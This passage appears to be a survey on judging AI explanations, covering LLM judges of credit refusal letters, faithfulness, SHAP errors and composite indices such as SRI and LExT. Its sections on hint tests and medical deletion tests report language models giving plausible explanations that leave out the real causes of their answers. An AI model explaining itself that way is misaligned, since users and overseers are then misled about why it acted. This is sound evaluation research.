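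Arunkumar V could test judges against the right answer because the programs could compute it. Three models acted as judges, and each assessed 2,800 explanations written by 20 language models. The judges saw the rules, the case, the decision and the explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were true of the case under the rules, whether the request would be allowed if the person changed the facts named as reasons and nothing else, and how good the explanation was overall for the person refused.

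The table shows how often the judges gave a 4 or 5 for correctness, and how well each rating separated explanations with recourse validity from those without it:

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

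Correctness was the wrong property to ask the judges about. When there were several reasons, even an exact computation of whether the explanations gave a true reason predicted recourse no better than chance. The judges' correctness ratings also barely separated explanations that disclosed a true reason from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56.

The outcome question worked very well for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B. Their average ratings also put the 20 explanation-writing models in almost the same order as the exact computation did. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prompt, reached an AUROC of only 0.67. Counting the facts in an explanation gave 0.75 in the full collection of more than 20,000 explanations. A good question is not enough if the judge can't work out the answer, and the only way to find out whether it can is to test it on cases with known outcomes.

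The high figures for overall quality should be read with caution because the judges rated quality immediately after considering the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question per prompt on a sample of 700 explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed about the same. A judge can answer a vague question more accurately when a specific one is next to it. A lender who removes one question from a prompt may therefore change the scores on the others.

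Recourse validity is a generous standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation does not say which. Three models wrote advice on what to change. When that advice had recourse validity, following it exactly worked in only 59% to 64% of cases.

The wording that helped the judges did not help the models that wrote the explanations. Asking those three models to tell people what would need to change left recourse validity almost unchanged or slightly lower. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised recourse validity by 0.14 to 0.61 for the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

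According to Arunkumar V, official US guidance on credit refusal notices is that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But in the cases with four or more independent reasons, an applicant would have had to change 4.5 facts on average to succeed.

### A narrow question that worked

The strongest evidence for narrow questions comes from *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026), in which models were asked to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. For example, a woman who hates coffee might still buy it every day if her job is to fetch it for her colleagues.

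Their judge, Gemma-4-31B, ran two natural language inference checks on each explanation rather than rating its quality. An explanation succeeded if it and the first statement together entailed the second statement, and if it did not contradict the first. The judge had already matched the majority view on 94% of the sentence pairs on which at least 80 of 100 people agreed.

Chan and colleagues then tried to fool the judge with explanations that reused words from both statements but didn't reconcile them. One pair of statements was that Americans suspected Communists had infiltrated Washington during the Cold War, and that Communists had assisted the American government. A person wrote the misleading explanation that Americans were eager to assist the government by reporting suspected Communists. This has Americans assisting the government instead of Communists.

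The judge accepted only 2% of such explanations when GPT-5.6 Terra wrote them and 6% when people wrote them. The 6% is 3 of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

Chan and colleagues used a different kind of misleading text from JUPE, which may explain why the two results appear to conflict even though both sets of judges answered a fairly definite question. Chan and colleagues' trap explanations did not support the conclusion. They resemble the controls in JUPE, which didn't make the judges more lenient either. The text that swayed the judges in JUPE supported a wrong answer. Together, the experiments suggest that judges are good at noticing when an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, and much worse at noticing when a well-argued conclusion conflicts with other evidence.

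The judge also did less well on 104 ordinary explanations, where its Cohen's kappa was 0.39 with one human annotator and 0.37 with the other. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.43, so part of the disagreement probably arose because the task was difficult. When the annotators agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 82% of the time.

Before a lender could use an entailment question to judge refusal letters, it would need to add a separate question about whether the letter gives any reason beyond the decision. A letter that reads only "We refused the loan because we do not lend to you" entails the refusal and contradicts nothing in the application, so it would pass both checks. In the contradiction task, an explanation that only repeated the second statement would fail because it conflicts with the first.

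### Wording a judge's question

A question is easier to validate when its answer would be different if the explanation were faulty. "Are the reasons correct?" fails this test when a letter gives one true reason and omits another that is just as decisive. The table gives narrower versions of some questions that a lender might ask:

| What the lender wants to know | Loose question | Narrower question |
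|---|---|---|
| Whether the letter matches the SHAP values | Is the letter accurate? | Does the letter give the credit history the same direction as the table? |
| Whether the applicant can use the letter | Are the reasons correct? | If the applicant changed only the facts named, would the decision change? |
| Whether an attack altered the explanation | How consistent are the two explanations? | Do both give the same main reason, with the same direction? |

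Narrow questions also make it possible to keep persuasive text out of the final decision. For example, with the answer key that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a reversed reason counts as an error however well the rest of the letter argues for it, provided the extraction is correct.

When a statistical model makes the decision, a judge alone can't answer the outcome question. The judges in Arunkumar V's tests could work out the outcome by reading the rules, but no judge can do this for a random forest with hundreds of trees. A shorter loan would probably lower the German applicant's estimated risk of 70%, but nobody can tell from the letter whether the risk would fall below the 25% cutoff. The lender can get the exact answer by changing the loan length in the application and running the credit model again, so the judge only has to identify which facts the letter names.

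The lender should test any wording on letters with known faults before relying on it. The test set should include fluent letters that reverse a reason, letters that omit a decisive reason, and letters that only restate the verdict. It should also include correct letters that sound odd, like the one about the "critical" credit history. If a new wording raises the rejection of faulty letters from 40% to 60% but the rejection of correct ones from 10% to 24%, discriminability stays at about 1.0, so the judge has become stricter without getting better at telling faulty letters from correct ones.

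## Faithfulness: what the three properties leave out

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a criminal court that sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the court but misdescribes the model may be the worst possible outcome, because the court will rely on reasoning that the model never used.

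They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to a language model judge. Comparing an explanation with the task's correct answer does not measure faithfulness either, because a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. If a credit model refuses people because their surnames are short, a faithful refusal letter gives the surname as the reason, even if that reason looks absurd.

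Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

### Narration errors and attribution errors

A letter based on SHAP values can misdescribe the credit model in two ways. In a narration error, the letter does not match the SHAP values. In an attribution error, the letter matches the SHAP values, but the values misrepresent the model.

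Narration errors are frequent when a small language model writes the text. Across four datasets on credit, employment and education, Van den Bulck and colleagues found that claude-sonnet-4-6 correctly stated whether a feature counted for or against the person for 98.6% of the main features, compared with 71.2% for gpt-4o-mini. In 86% of these direction errors, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Among Saudi employees, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

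In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who asked for a loan of the same amount to fund a venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default, and the size of the loan had by far the largest attribution. The explanation written by phi-2, a small language model, omitted the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, all of which had lowered the estimate. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case does not give a failure rate.

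An answer key like the one for the German loan letter can catch such errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also sends the errors back for correction. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this kind of check, it caught every narrative they had deliberately made wrong and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones.

A judge given both the letter and the SHAP table can check for narration errors in the same way, but not for attribution errors, because nothing in its prompt shows how the credit model behaves.

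Suppose a credit model considers only an applicant's postcode. It gives everyone from one district a risk of 70%, and the average over all applicants is 30%. Everyone in that district has a low income, and everyone elsewhere has a high one. To calculate SHAP values, a program has to decide which values a missing feature can take:

| Values allowed for the missing feature | SHAP value of postcode | SHAP value of income |
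|---|---|---|
| Those of any applicant | 40 points | 0 points |
| Only those of applicants who match on the known feature | 20 points | 20 points |

With matching, a low income is enough to reveal the district, so whichever feature is added first gets all 40 points, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 20. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, with no single correct answer. But a letter about the model's reasons is wrong if it gives 20 points to a feature the model ignores.

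Suppose another model gives equal weight to postcode and income and makes the same predictions for all existing applicants. With matching, both models have the same SHAP values, so the judge receives the same table and the same letter for each. It has no basis for giving them different scores, although a letter that attributes the prediction to income is true of one model and false of the other. The lender can tell the models apart by entering an invented applicant from the district with a high income. The postcode model will still predict 70%, and the other model will predict less.

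Similar problems arise with real data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 features of a language model's internal activity with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the directions did not agree significantly. A language model's internal features are very different from the inputs of a credit model, so these figures show that SHAP can fail, but not how often it fails in lending.

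A letter can be free of both kinds of error and still leave out something important. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a record of past default ranked only 16th of 17 features by SHAP. But the model relied heavily on the lender's own loan grade, which they say already reflects past defaults. An accurate letter would mention the grade but not the default that contributed to it.

### From three good scores to trust

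The case for trusting an explanation that scores well on plausibility, stability and internal consistency can be set out as an argument:

- The reasons in the letter are sensible grounds for the decision.
- Small changes to the application leave those reasons the same.
- The letter does not conflict with itself, with the prediction or with letters about related cases.
- A letter would be unlikely to have all these qualities unless it gave the model's real reasons.
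- The applicant can therefore trust the letter.

Judges and similarity measures can provide imperfect evidence for the claims about the letter itself. The claim that only real reasons would produce such a letter needs separate support, and the postcode model shows how it can be false.

Suppose this lender's letters always cite income, although income plays no part in its decisions. Refused applicants read that their income is too low, and approved applicants read that it is high enough. The letters are plausible because low income is a sensible ground for refusing a loan. They are stable because small changes to an application affect neither the prediction nor the letter. They are consistent with one another because every refused applicant has a lower income than every approved one. Unlike a constant explanation, they also change whenever the decision changes. A judge could give them full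 marks, and the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) could be close to 1 under any attack that left the postcode unchanged.

Testing the letters on changed cases would expose them only if some cases separated postcode from income. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real records because invented ones can be unrealistic. But no real applicant from the district has a high income, so real records also preserve the correlation that hides the postcode model's reasons. The lender would have to invent such an applicant and accept that the case is unusual.

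Researchers sometimes use instability as evidence against faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. They point out that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

Correlated features cause a further problem when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with such features, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature), because retraining can produce models that rank the features in opposite orders. If one version of a credit model relies on postcode and the next on income, a faithful letter has to change. Averaging over many versions gives a stable result, but it can only report the two features as tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68%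 showed this kind of instability.

### Repeated answers and deleted concepts

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured stability and faithfulness on the same explanations. They gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five answers. The models had to write out their reasoning, list three to five key clinical concepts, choose an answer and state their confidence.

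To measure stability, Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the embedding similarity of the written reasoning over all 45 pairs of runs. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time, asking again after each deletion. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer.

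One question concerned a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not. In all, three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. One of those three concepts was DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own diagnosis. The paper's summary of the case does not mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what there was to delete.

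Over all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. The table gives the results for each model. The final column is not from the paper and estimates how often the answer would change by chance:

| Model | Correct answers | Similarity of reasoning | Answer consistency | Faithfulness score | Chance changes (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
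| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 82% | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Among the six models, those with more stable reasoning tended to have lower faithfulness scores. DeepSeek-R1 had the least similar reasoning from run to run and the highest faithfulness score, while MiniMax-M2.5 had very similar reasoning and the lowest score. The rank correlation between stability and faithfulness is about −0.8, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

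Bolla and colleagues emphasise a correlation between faithfulness and how consistently a model gives the same answer, not how consistently it words its reasoning. Across 900 combinations of model and question, faithfulness scores tended to be lower when answers were more consistent (a rank correlation of −0.466). They were also lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models may reach many correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible reasons.

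Chance could produce part of this pattern. A model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes change its answer when asked the same question again. If its most common answer has probability p, two runs agree with probability at most p, so they differ at least 1 − p of the time. The final column gives this minimum for each model, calculated from its answer consistency and assuming that the deletion test used the same temperature as the ten runs. Chance alone could account for nearly the whole score for OpenBioLLM-8B, but the minimum for DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller than its score. The paper reports no control in which the models answered an unaltered question again, so the size of the chance effect is unknown.

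The score can also be too low. If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used both. The same would happen with the family that the public housing rules excluded for two independent reasons. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a question may contain redundant clues, that deletion can make it incoherent, and that a model may answer from its general medical knowledge instead. They therefore present the score as a measure of how sensitive the answer is to the text, not as evidence of the model's internal mechanism.

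Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider deletion tests unsuitable for language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*, partly because removing even a comma can change an answer. This objection is weaker for a credit model like the German random forest. Once trained, the forest always gives the same prediction for the same application, so a lender can change one feature and attribute any difference in the prediction to that change. To account for redundant reasons, the lender would also have to change several features together.

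### Hints that explanations leave out

When a language model makes the prediction itself, researchers can change the prompt in a way that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions the change. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a model that was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence about football. The model answered yes, on the grounds that throw-ins are common. When the two answer options were swapped, it answered no, on the grounds that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

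Mayne and colleagues place *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in the same line of research. Tests of this kind add a cue that biases the model and measure how often its explanations acknowledge the cue.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a large test on 12 open-weight models that write out their thinking before they give a visible answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

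| Where the model's text acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

Mayne and colleagues object that such tests work only on models that hints can easily mislead, so the tests will become less informative as models improve. Hints still influenced thousands of answers from these open-weight models, so the tests remained informative for them. But hints are an artificial cause, and a model that leaves them out of its explanations may still describe its ordinary reasons fairly well.

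*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* compared models' stated reasons with SHAP values and found one clear mismatch. Three language models all stated that a high debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but for one of them, the SHAP values indicated that high ratios pushed its prediction towards repayment. The mismatch could mean that the model misreported its reasons or that SHAP misdescribed the model.

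Asking a judge to read the reasoning does not solve the problem. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether judges notice missing steps and steps that do not follow. It calls these failures of faithfulness, but they are closer to failures of internal consistency, because they concern whether the text supports its answer. The judges still overestimated how complete the reasoning was after the researchers removed steps from it.

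### What explanations help people predict and do

Mayne and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by its predictive value. By that standard, the explanations in their study were partly faithful. On average, they removed 42.8% of the prediction error for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues' analysis of failures is also fairly reassuring about hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, seriously misleading explanations were more common if the changed case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated reasons and were not covering up social bias.

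Hong and Roth found that step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage and the question, rather than about the Llama model in particular.

People gained much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly expected it to rate police work as dangerous.

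Better performance would not always prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlighting would not show why the model gave its answers. Asking users to predict how the model responds to a changed input is a more demanding test, because random highlighting would not help them.

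Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. They would treat a language model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, not as an account of the model's reasoning. A doctor, for example, could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. Measuring what people do can also reveal differences that surveys miss. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations significantly improved participants' performance, but participants' survey answers alone would have suggested that empty explanations were just as good.

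Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as questionably faithful but potentially very useful for action, yet they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether these positions conflict depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's income is low can check the payslips and decide how much it matters, whatever the credit model's real reason was. The applicant, however, needs to know what would change the model's decision. If the model refused the loan because of the postcode, an applicant who finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will get another refusal.

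## Combining several scores into one index

A refusal letter can score well on plausibility and stability but badly on faithfulness. A composite index uses a formula to combine such conflicting scores into one number. Governments and researchers have long used these indices to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used guide. It concerns countries, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations. The builder of an index has to choose the components, put them on one scale, weight them, combine them and test how much the result depends on these choices.

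### Choosing and scaling the components

The OECD recommends defining what the index should measure first, rather than starting from whatever data are available. For example, an index of innovation performance should count new products but not research spending, because otherwise a country that spent heavily and invented little would score well.

The first version of the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) combined plausibility and stability, so explanations that became less stable but more plausible could keep the same score. The second version drops plausibility, which makes it easier to interpret. Neither version includes faithfulness, which is harder to measure. The OECD warns that leaving out what is difficult to measure can lead to bad decisions.

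The components then need a common scale. A common method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Rescaling with the theoretical limits of −1 and 1 turns a cosine of 0.92 into 0.96. If the builder instead uses the lowest and highest observed values, say 0.60 and 1.00, the result is 0.80. Adding one odd application with a cosine of −0.20 would then raise the rescaled score to 0.93, although the original case had not changed.

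Rajhans and Khawarey scale each model's drift in SHAP values by its drift under the strongest attack. A model whose drift rises from 0.01 to 0.02 as the attack gets stronger therefore has the same scaled drift as one whose drift rises from 0.10 to 0.20. They advise using their index to follow one model across attack strengths, not to compare how much different models drift.

### Weights and double counting

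Most composite indices weight all components equally. According to the OECD, equal weighting implies that every component is worth the same and can disguise a lack of evidence for any particular weights. In the SRI, a gain of 0.1 in the rank correlation exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 in the judge's score. A credit officer might not accept that exchange if the gain came from the order of two unimportant features and the loss from a contradiction.

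Double counting occurs when two components measure the same thing, which then receives the weight of both. In SRI, the cosine and the rank correlation both compare the SHAP values directly, so this comparison has two thirds of the weight. Suppose both measures are 0.95 but the judge gives only 0.20, perhaps because a minor reason has changed direction. SRI is then 0.70. If Baviskar averaged the two SHAP comparisons first and then averaged the result with the judge's score, the same scores would give (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575, which is below the 0.65 threshold for manual review.

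A high correlation between two components can indicate double counting but does not prove it. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD points out that the two could still represent different aspects of adopting the technology, so whoever builds the index also has to consider what each component means.

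Experts can set the weights by dividing 100 points among the components, and statistical methods can derive weights from the correlations among them. These approaches often produce different weights. The OECD tried several weighting methods on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight measures such as patents, telephones and schooling. Patents received 17% of the weight under a statistical method and 9% when experts compared the measures in pairs. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights from the paired comparisons.

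Expert weights can also be misunderstood. In a weighted average, the weights determine how much one score must rise to offset a fall in another, not how important each score is in general. If credit officers call the judge's score "twice as important" as the cosine, a gain of 0.2 in the cosine will fully offset a loss of 0.1 in the judge's score, which they may not have meant.

### Compensation

When a good score can make up for a bad one, the index is compensatory. The formula determines how far this goes. The table applies four formulas to component scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, along with the response that Baviskar attaches to each result:

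| Method | Calculation | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.70 | Closer monitoring |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 | 0.57 | Manual review |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.20) | 0.42 | Quarantine |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.20 | Quarantine |

Only the arithmetic mean, which SRI uses, stays above the threshold for manual review. Baviskar set the thresholds for that formula, so a lender that switched to a different formula would need new ones.

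The OECD gives the example of two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four measures. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point increase in one of the second country's scores adds only 4%. A one-point gain therefore raises the geometric mean most when it is made on the weakest component.

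A formula that gives more weight to low scores also magnifies errors in them. If the judge's score of 0.20 could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the arithmetic mean ranges from 0.68 to 0.72, but the harmonic mean ranges from 0.34 to 0.49. A lender using the harmonic mean would therefore need a more reliable judge.

The geometric mean also requires positive scores, and the rank correlation in SRI can be negative. In the earlier worked example, the cosine was 0.66, the rank correlation −0.80 and the judge's score 0.40. Replacing the negative value with 0 makes the geometric mean 0, whatever the other scores are. Rescaling the cosine and the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1 instead gives a geometric mean of 0.32. With the arithmetic mean, the same two corrections gave 0.35 and 0.44, so the choice of correction matters much more for the geometric mean.

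### Testing the choices

Sensitivity analysis recalculates an index under different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusions change. The OECD did this for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, randomly varying the scaling, the weights, the method of combination and which component, if any, to leave out. On average, a country's ranking moved by almost three places. The method of combination had the largest effect on its own. South Korea, for example, ranked fifth with an arithmetic mean and sixteenth with a geometric mean. Scaling had almost no effect. In a second analysis, which always used an arithmetic mean, the rankings varied much less.

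The same kind of test is possible with the SRI components that Baviskar published for calm and stress periods:

| Version of SRI | Calm | Stress | Response in stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.897 | 0.680 | Closer monitoring |
| Geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.679 | Closer monitoring |
| Lowest component | 0.880 | 0.640 | Manual review |
| Without the judge | 0.905 | 0.685 | Closer monitoring |
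| Without the cosine | 0.885 | 0.655 | Closer monitoring |
| Without the rank correlation | 0.900 | 0.700 | Closer monitoring |
| Cosine and rank correlation rescaled | 0.928 | 0.785 | None |

Every version of the formula gives a lower value in the stress period, but the response varies by version, from none to manual review. Removing the judge changes SRI by less than 0.01 in either period, so the judge has almost no influence on the published result.

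The geometric mean makes no visible difference here because the three averages in each period are close together. The three scores for an individual application could be much further apart. If Baviskar calculated the geometric mean or the minimum for each application and then averaged the results, the values would be no higher than those in the table.

### LExT: plausibility and faithfulness in medicine

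Shailya and colleagues designed LExT, the Language Explanation Trustworthiness score, to reward medical explanations that are both plausible and faithful. With P for plausibility and F for faithfulness,

LExT = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2 × (P + F))

The first term is the ordinary average, and the second penalizes any gap between the two scores. The expression simplifies to 2PF / (P + F), the harmonic mean. F1 is the same formula applied to precision and recall.

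Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. To measure correctness, a program compares an embedding of the model's explanation with an embedding of an expert's. Even a blank explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to one expert text, so the program multiplies the similarity by a weight based on medical terms:

weight = (terms shared with the expert / terms in the model's explanation)^0.2

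The weight is 0.87 if the expert's text contains half of the model's terms and 0 if it contains none. When this comparison fails, a larger model (Llama 70B) writes a question that the explanation would answer, and the program compares it with the original question. Consistency is 1 minus the variance described earlier, calculated over either five repeated runs or three paraphrased prompts.

Faithfulness has three parts:

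- *Question score.* Llama 70B writes questions based on the explanation. The model under test then decides whether the explanation answers each one, and the score is the share of yes answers.
- *Counterfactual stability.* Llama 70B rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The model under test gets 1 point for switching its answer, 0 for giving no meaningful response and −1 for keeping its answer. The program rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.
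- *Contextual faithfulness.* The model under test names five important words, and the program removes them all. If the model does not notice that information is missing, it scores 0. Otherwise, the program removes the words one at a time, and the score is the share of "Unknown" responses.

Shailya and colleagues tested six models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on Q-Pain, a set of clinical cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The first three models in the table had extra training on medical text.

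| Model | P, Q-Pain | F, Q-Pain | LExT, Q-Pain | P, PubMedQA | F, PubMedQA | LExT, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
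| Phi 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The harmonic mean formally weights plausibility and faithfulness equally, but faithfulness almost entirely determines the ranking. Plausibility ranges only from 0.63 to 0.79, partly because the consistency formula is so insensitive that every model scores between 0.96 and 1.00. The harmonic mean limits how much a high score on plausibility or faithfulness can offset a low score on the other, but plausibility is itself an ordinary average, which allows such offsetting among its components. On PubMedQA, Meditron's correctness was only 0.28, but its consistency of 0.99 raised its plausibility to 0.64.

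According to the paper, each dimension is the average of its components, but in 11 of the 12 cases, the published faithfulness score equals the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness alone. The question score seems to have been left out.

This affects one of the paper's conclusions, that Llama 3 gives more trustworthy explanations than the medically trained MMed-Llama 3. On PubMedQA, their published scores are 0.534 and 0.518, but including the question score changes them to 0.520 and 0.549, which reverses the order. The conclusion still holds on Q-Pain, where Llama 3 has a much larger lead.

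Whether the components measure faithfulness is also doubtful. Counterfactual stability tests whether a model follows an explanation it is given, which reveals little about how it reached its original answer. Meditron had the second-highest contextual faithfulness on Q-Pain (0.589), but Shailya and colleagues attribute this to the model answering "Unknown" by default.

### RobustExplain: four measures of similarity

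The *RobustExplain* index, with which Zhang and colleagues test how noise in a shopper's history alters the explanation of a recommendation, combines four measures:

- *Semantic similarity* is the cosine between lists of word counts for the two explanations.
- *Keyword stability* is the Jaccard index of the two sets of keywords.
- *Structural consistency* is BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words.
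- *Length stability* is 1 − (difference in length / length of the longer explanation).

The index is a weighted average:

robustness = w₁ × semantic + w₂ × keyword + w₃ × structural + w₄ × length

The weights add up to 1. Semantic similarity has the largest weight and keyword stability the second largest, but the paper does not give their values.

The shop data are synthetic, with 200 products and 100 shoppers. For 20 of the shoppers, Zhang and colleagues applied five kinds of change, each at five levels of severity. They added random products, shuffled the order of the history, added products from categories the shopper rarely used, replaced products to imitate a change of taste, or deleted details such as dates and ratings. This gave 500 pairs of explanations for each of four models:

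| Model | Semantic | Keyword | Structural | Length | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.638 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.742 | 0.532 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 0.612 | 0.489 | 0.387 | 0.721 | 0.519 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.583 | 0.461 | 0.362 | 0.698 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.579 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.695 | 0.492 |

The largest model leads on every component, so it would rank first under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change a ranking only when the order of the models differs between components.

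No fixed weights can produce the published index values, however. The largest model leads the 14-billion-parameter Qwen by 0.018 to 0.026 on the four components. A weighted average of these gaps must also fall in that range, but the published gap in the index is only 0.013. Either the index comes from different data than the components, or it was miscalculated.

Despite its name, the semantic measure compares only word counts, so it has the same trouble with negations and paraphrases as other measures of word overlap. The keyword and structural measures also count shared words, and the three correlate with one another at 0.58 to 0.72, so the index mostly measures wording three times.

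The average index fell only slightly, from 0.533 with the mildest changes to a shopper's history to 0.524 with the most severe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to a shopper's general preferences rather than to individual purchases. Alternatively, a model may word its explanation differently each time, even when the history stays the same. In that case, the index would be well below 1 before any change to the history, and more severe changes would make little difference. Comparing two explanations of an unchanged history would distinguish these possibilities, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

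The researchers also caution that a score near 0.5 is not necessarily a failure. In one example, a model recommended a skincare product because of a shopper's interest in beauty products. After they added sports products to the shopper's history, the explanation also mentioned an active lifestyle. This change lowers the index, but it may be reasonable if the new purchases reflect a real interest.

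### The three indices compared

| | SRI | LExT | RobustExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Credit predictions | Medical answers | Product recommendations |
| What it measures | Similarity of explanations before and after an attack | Agreement with an expert's text, steadiness, and responses to altered text | Similarity of explanations before and after a change in the shopper's history |
| Use of a judge | A language model scores consistency from 0 to 1 | The tested model answers yes-or-no questions about its own explanation | None |
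| Combination | Arithmetic mean with equal weights | Arithmetic means within P and F, then a harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean with unpublished weights |
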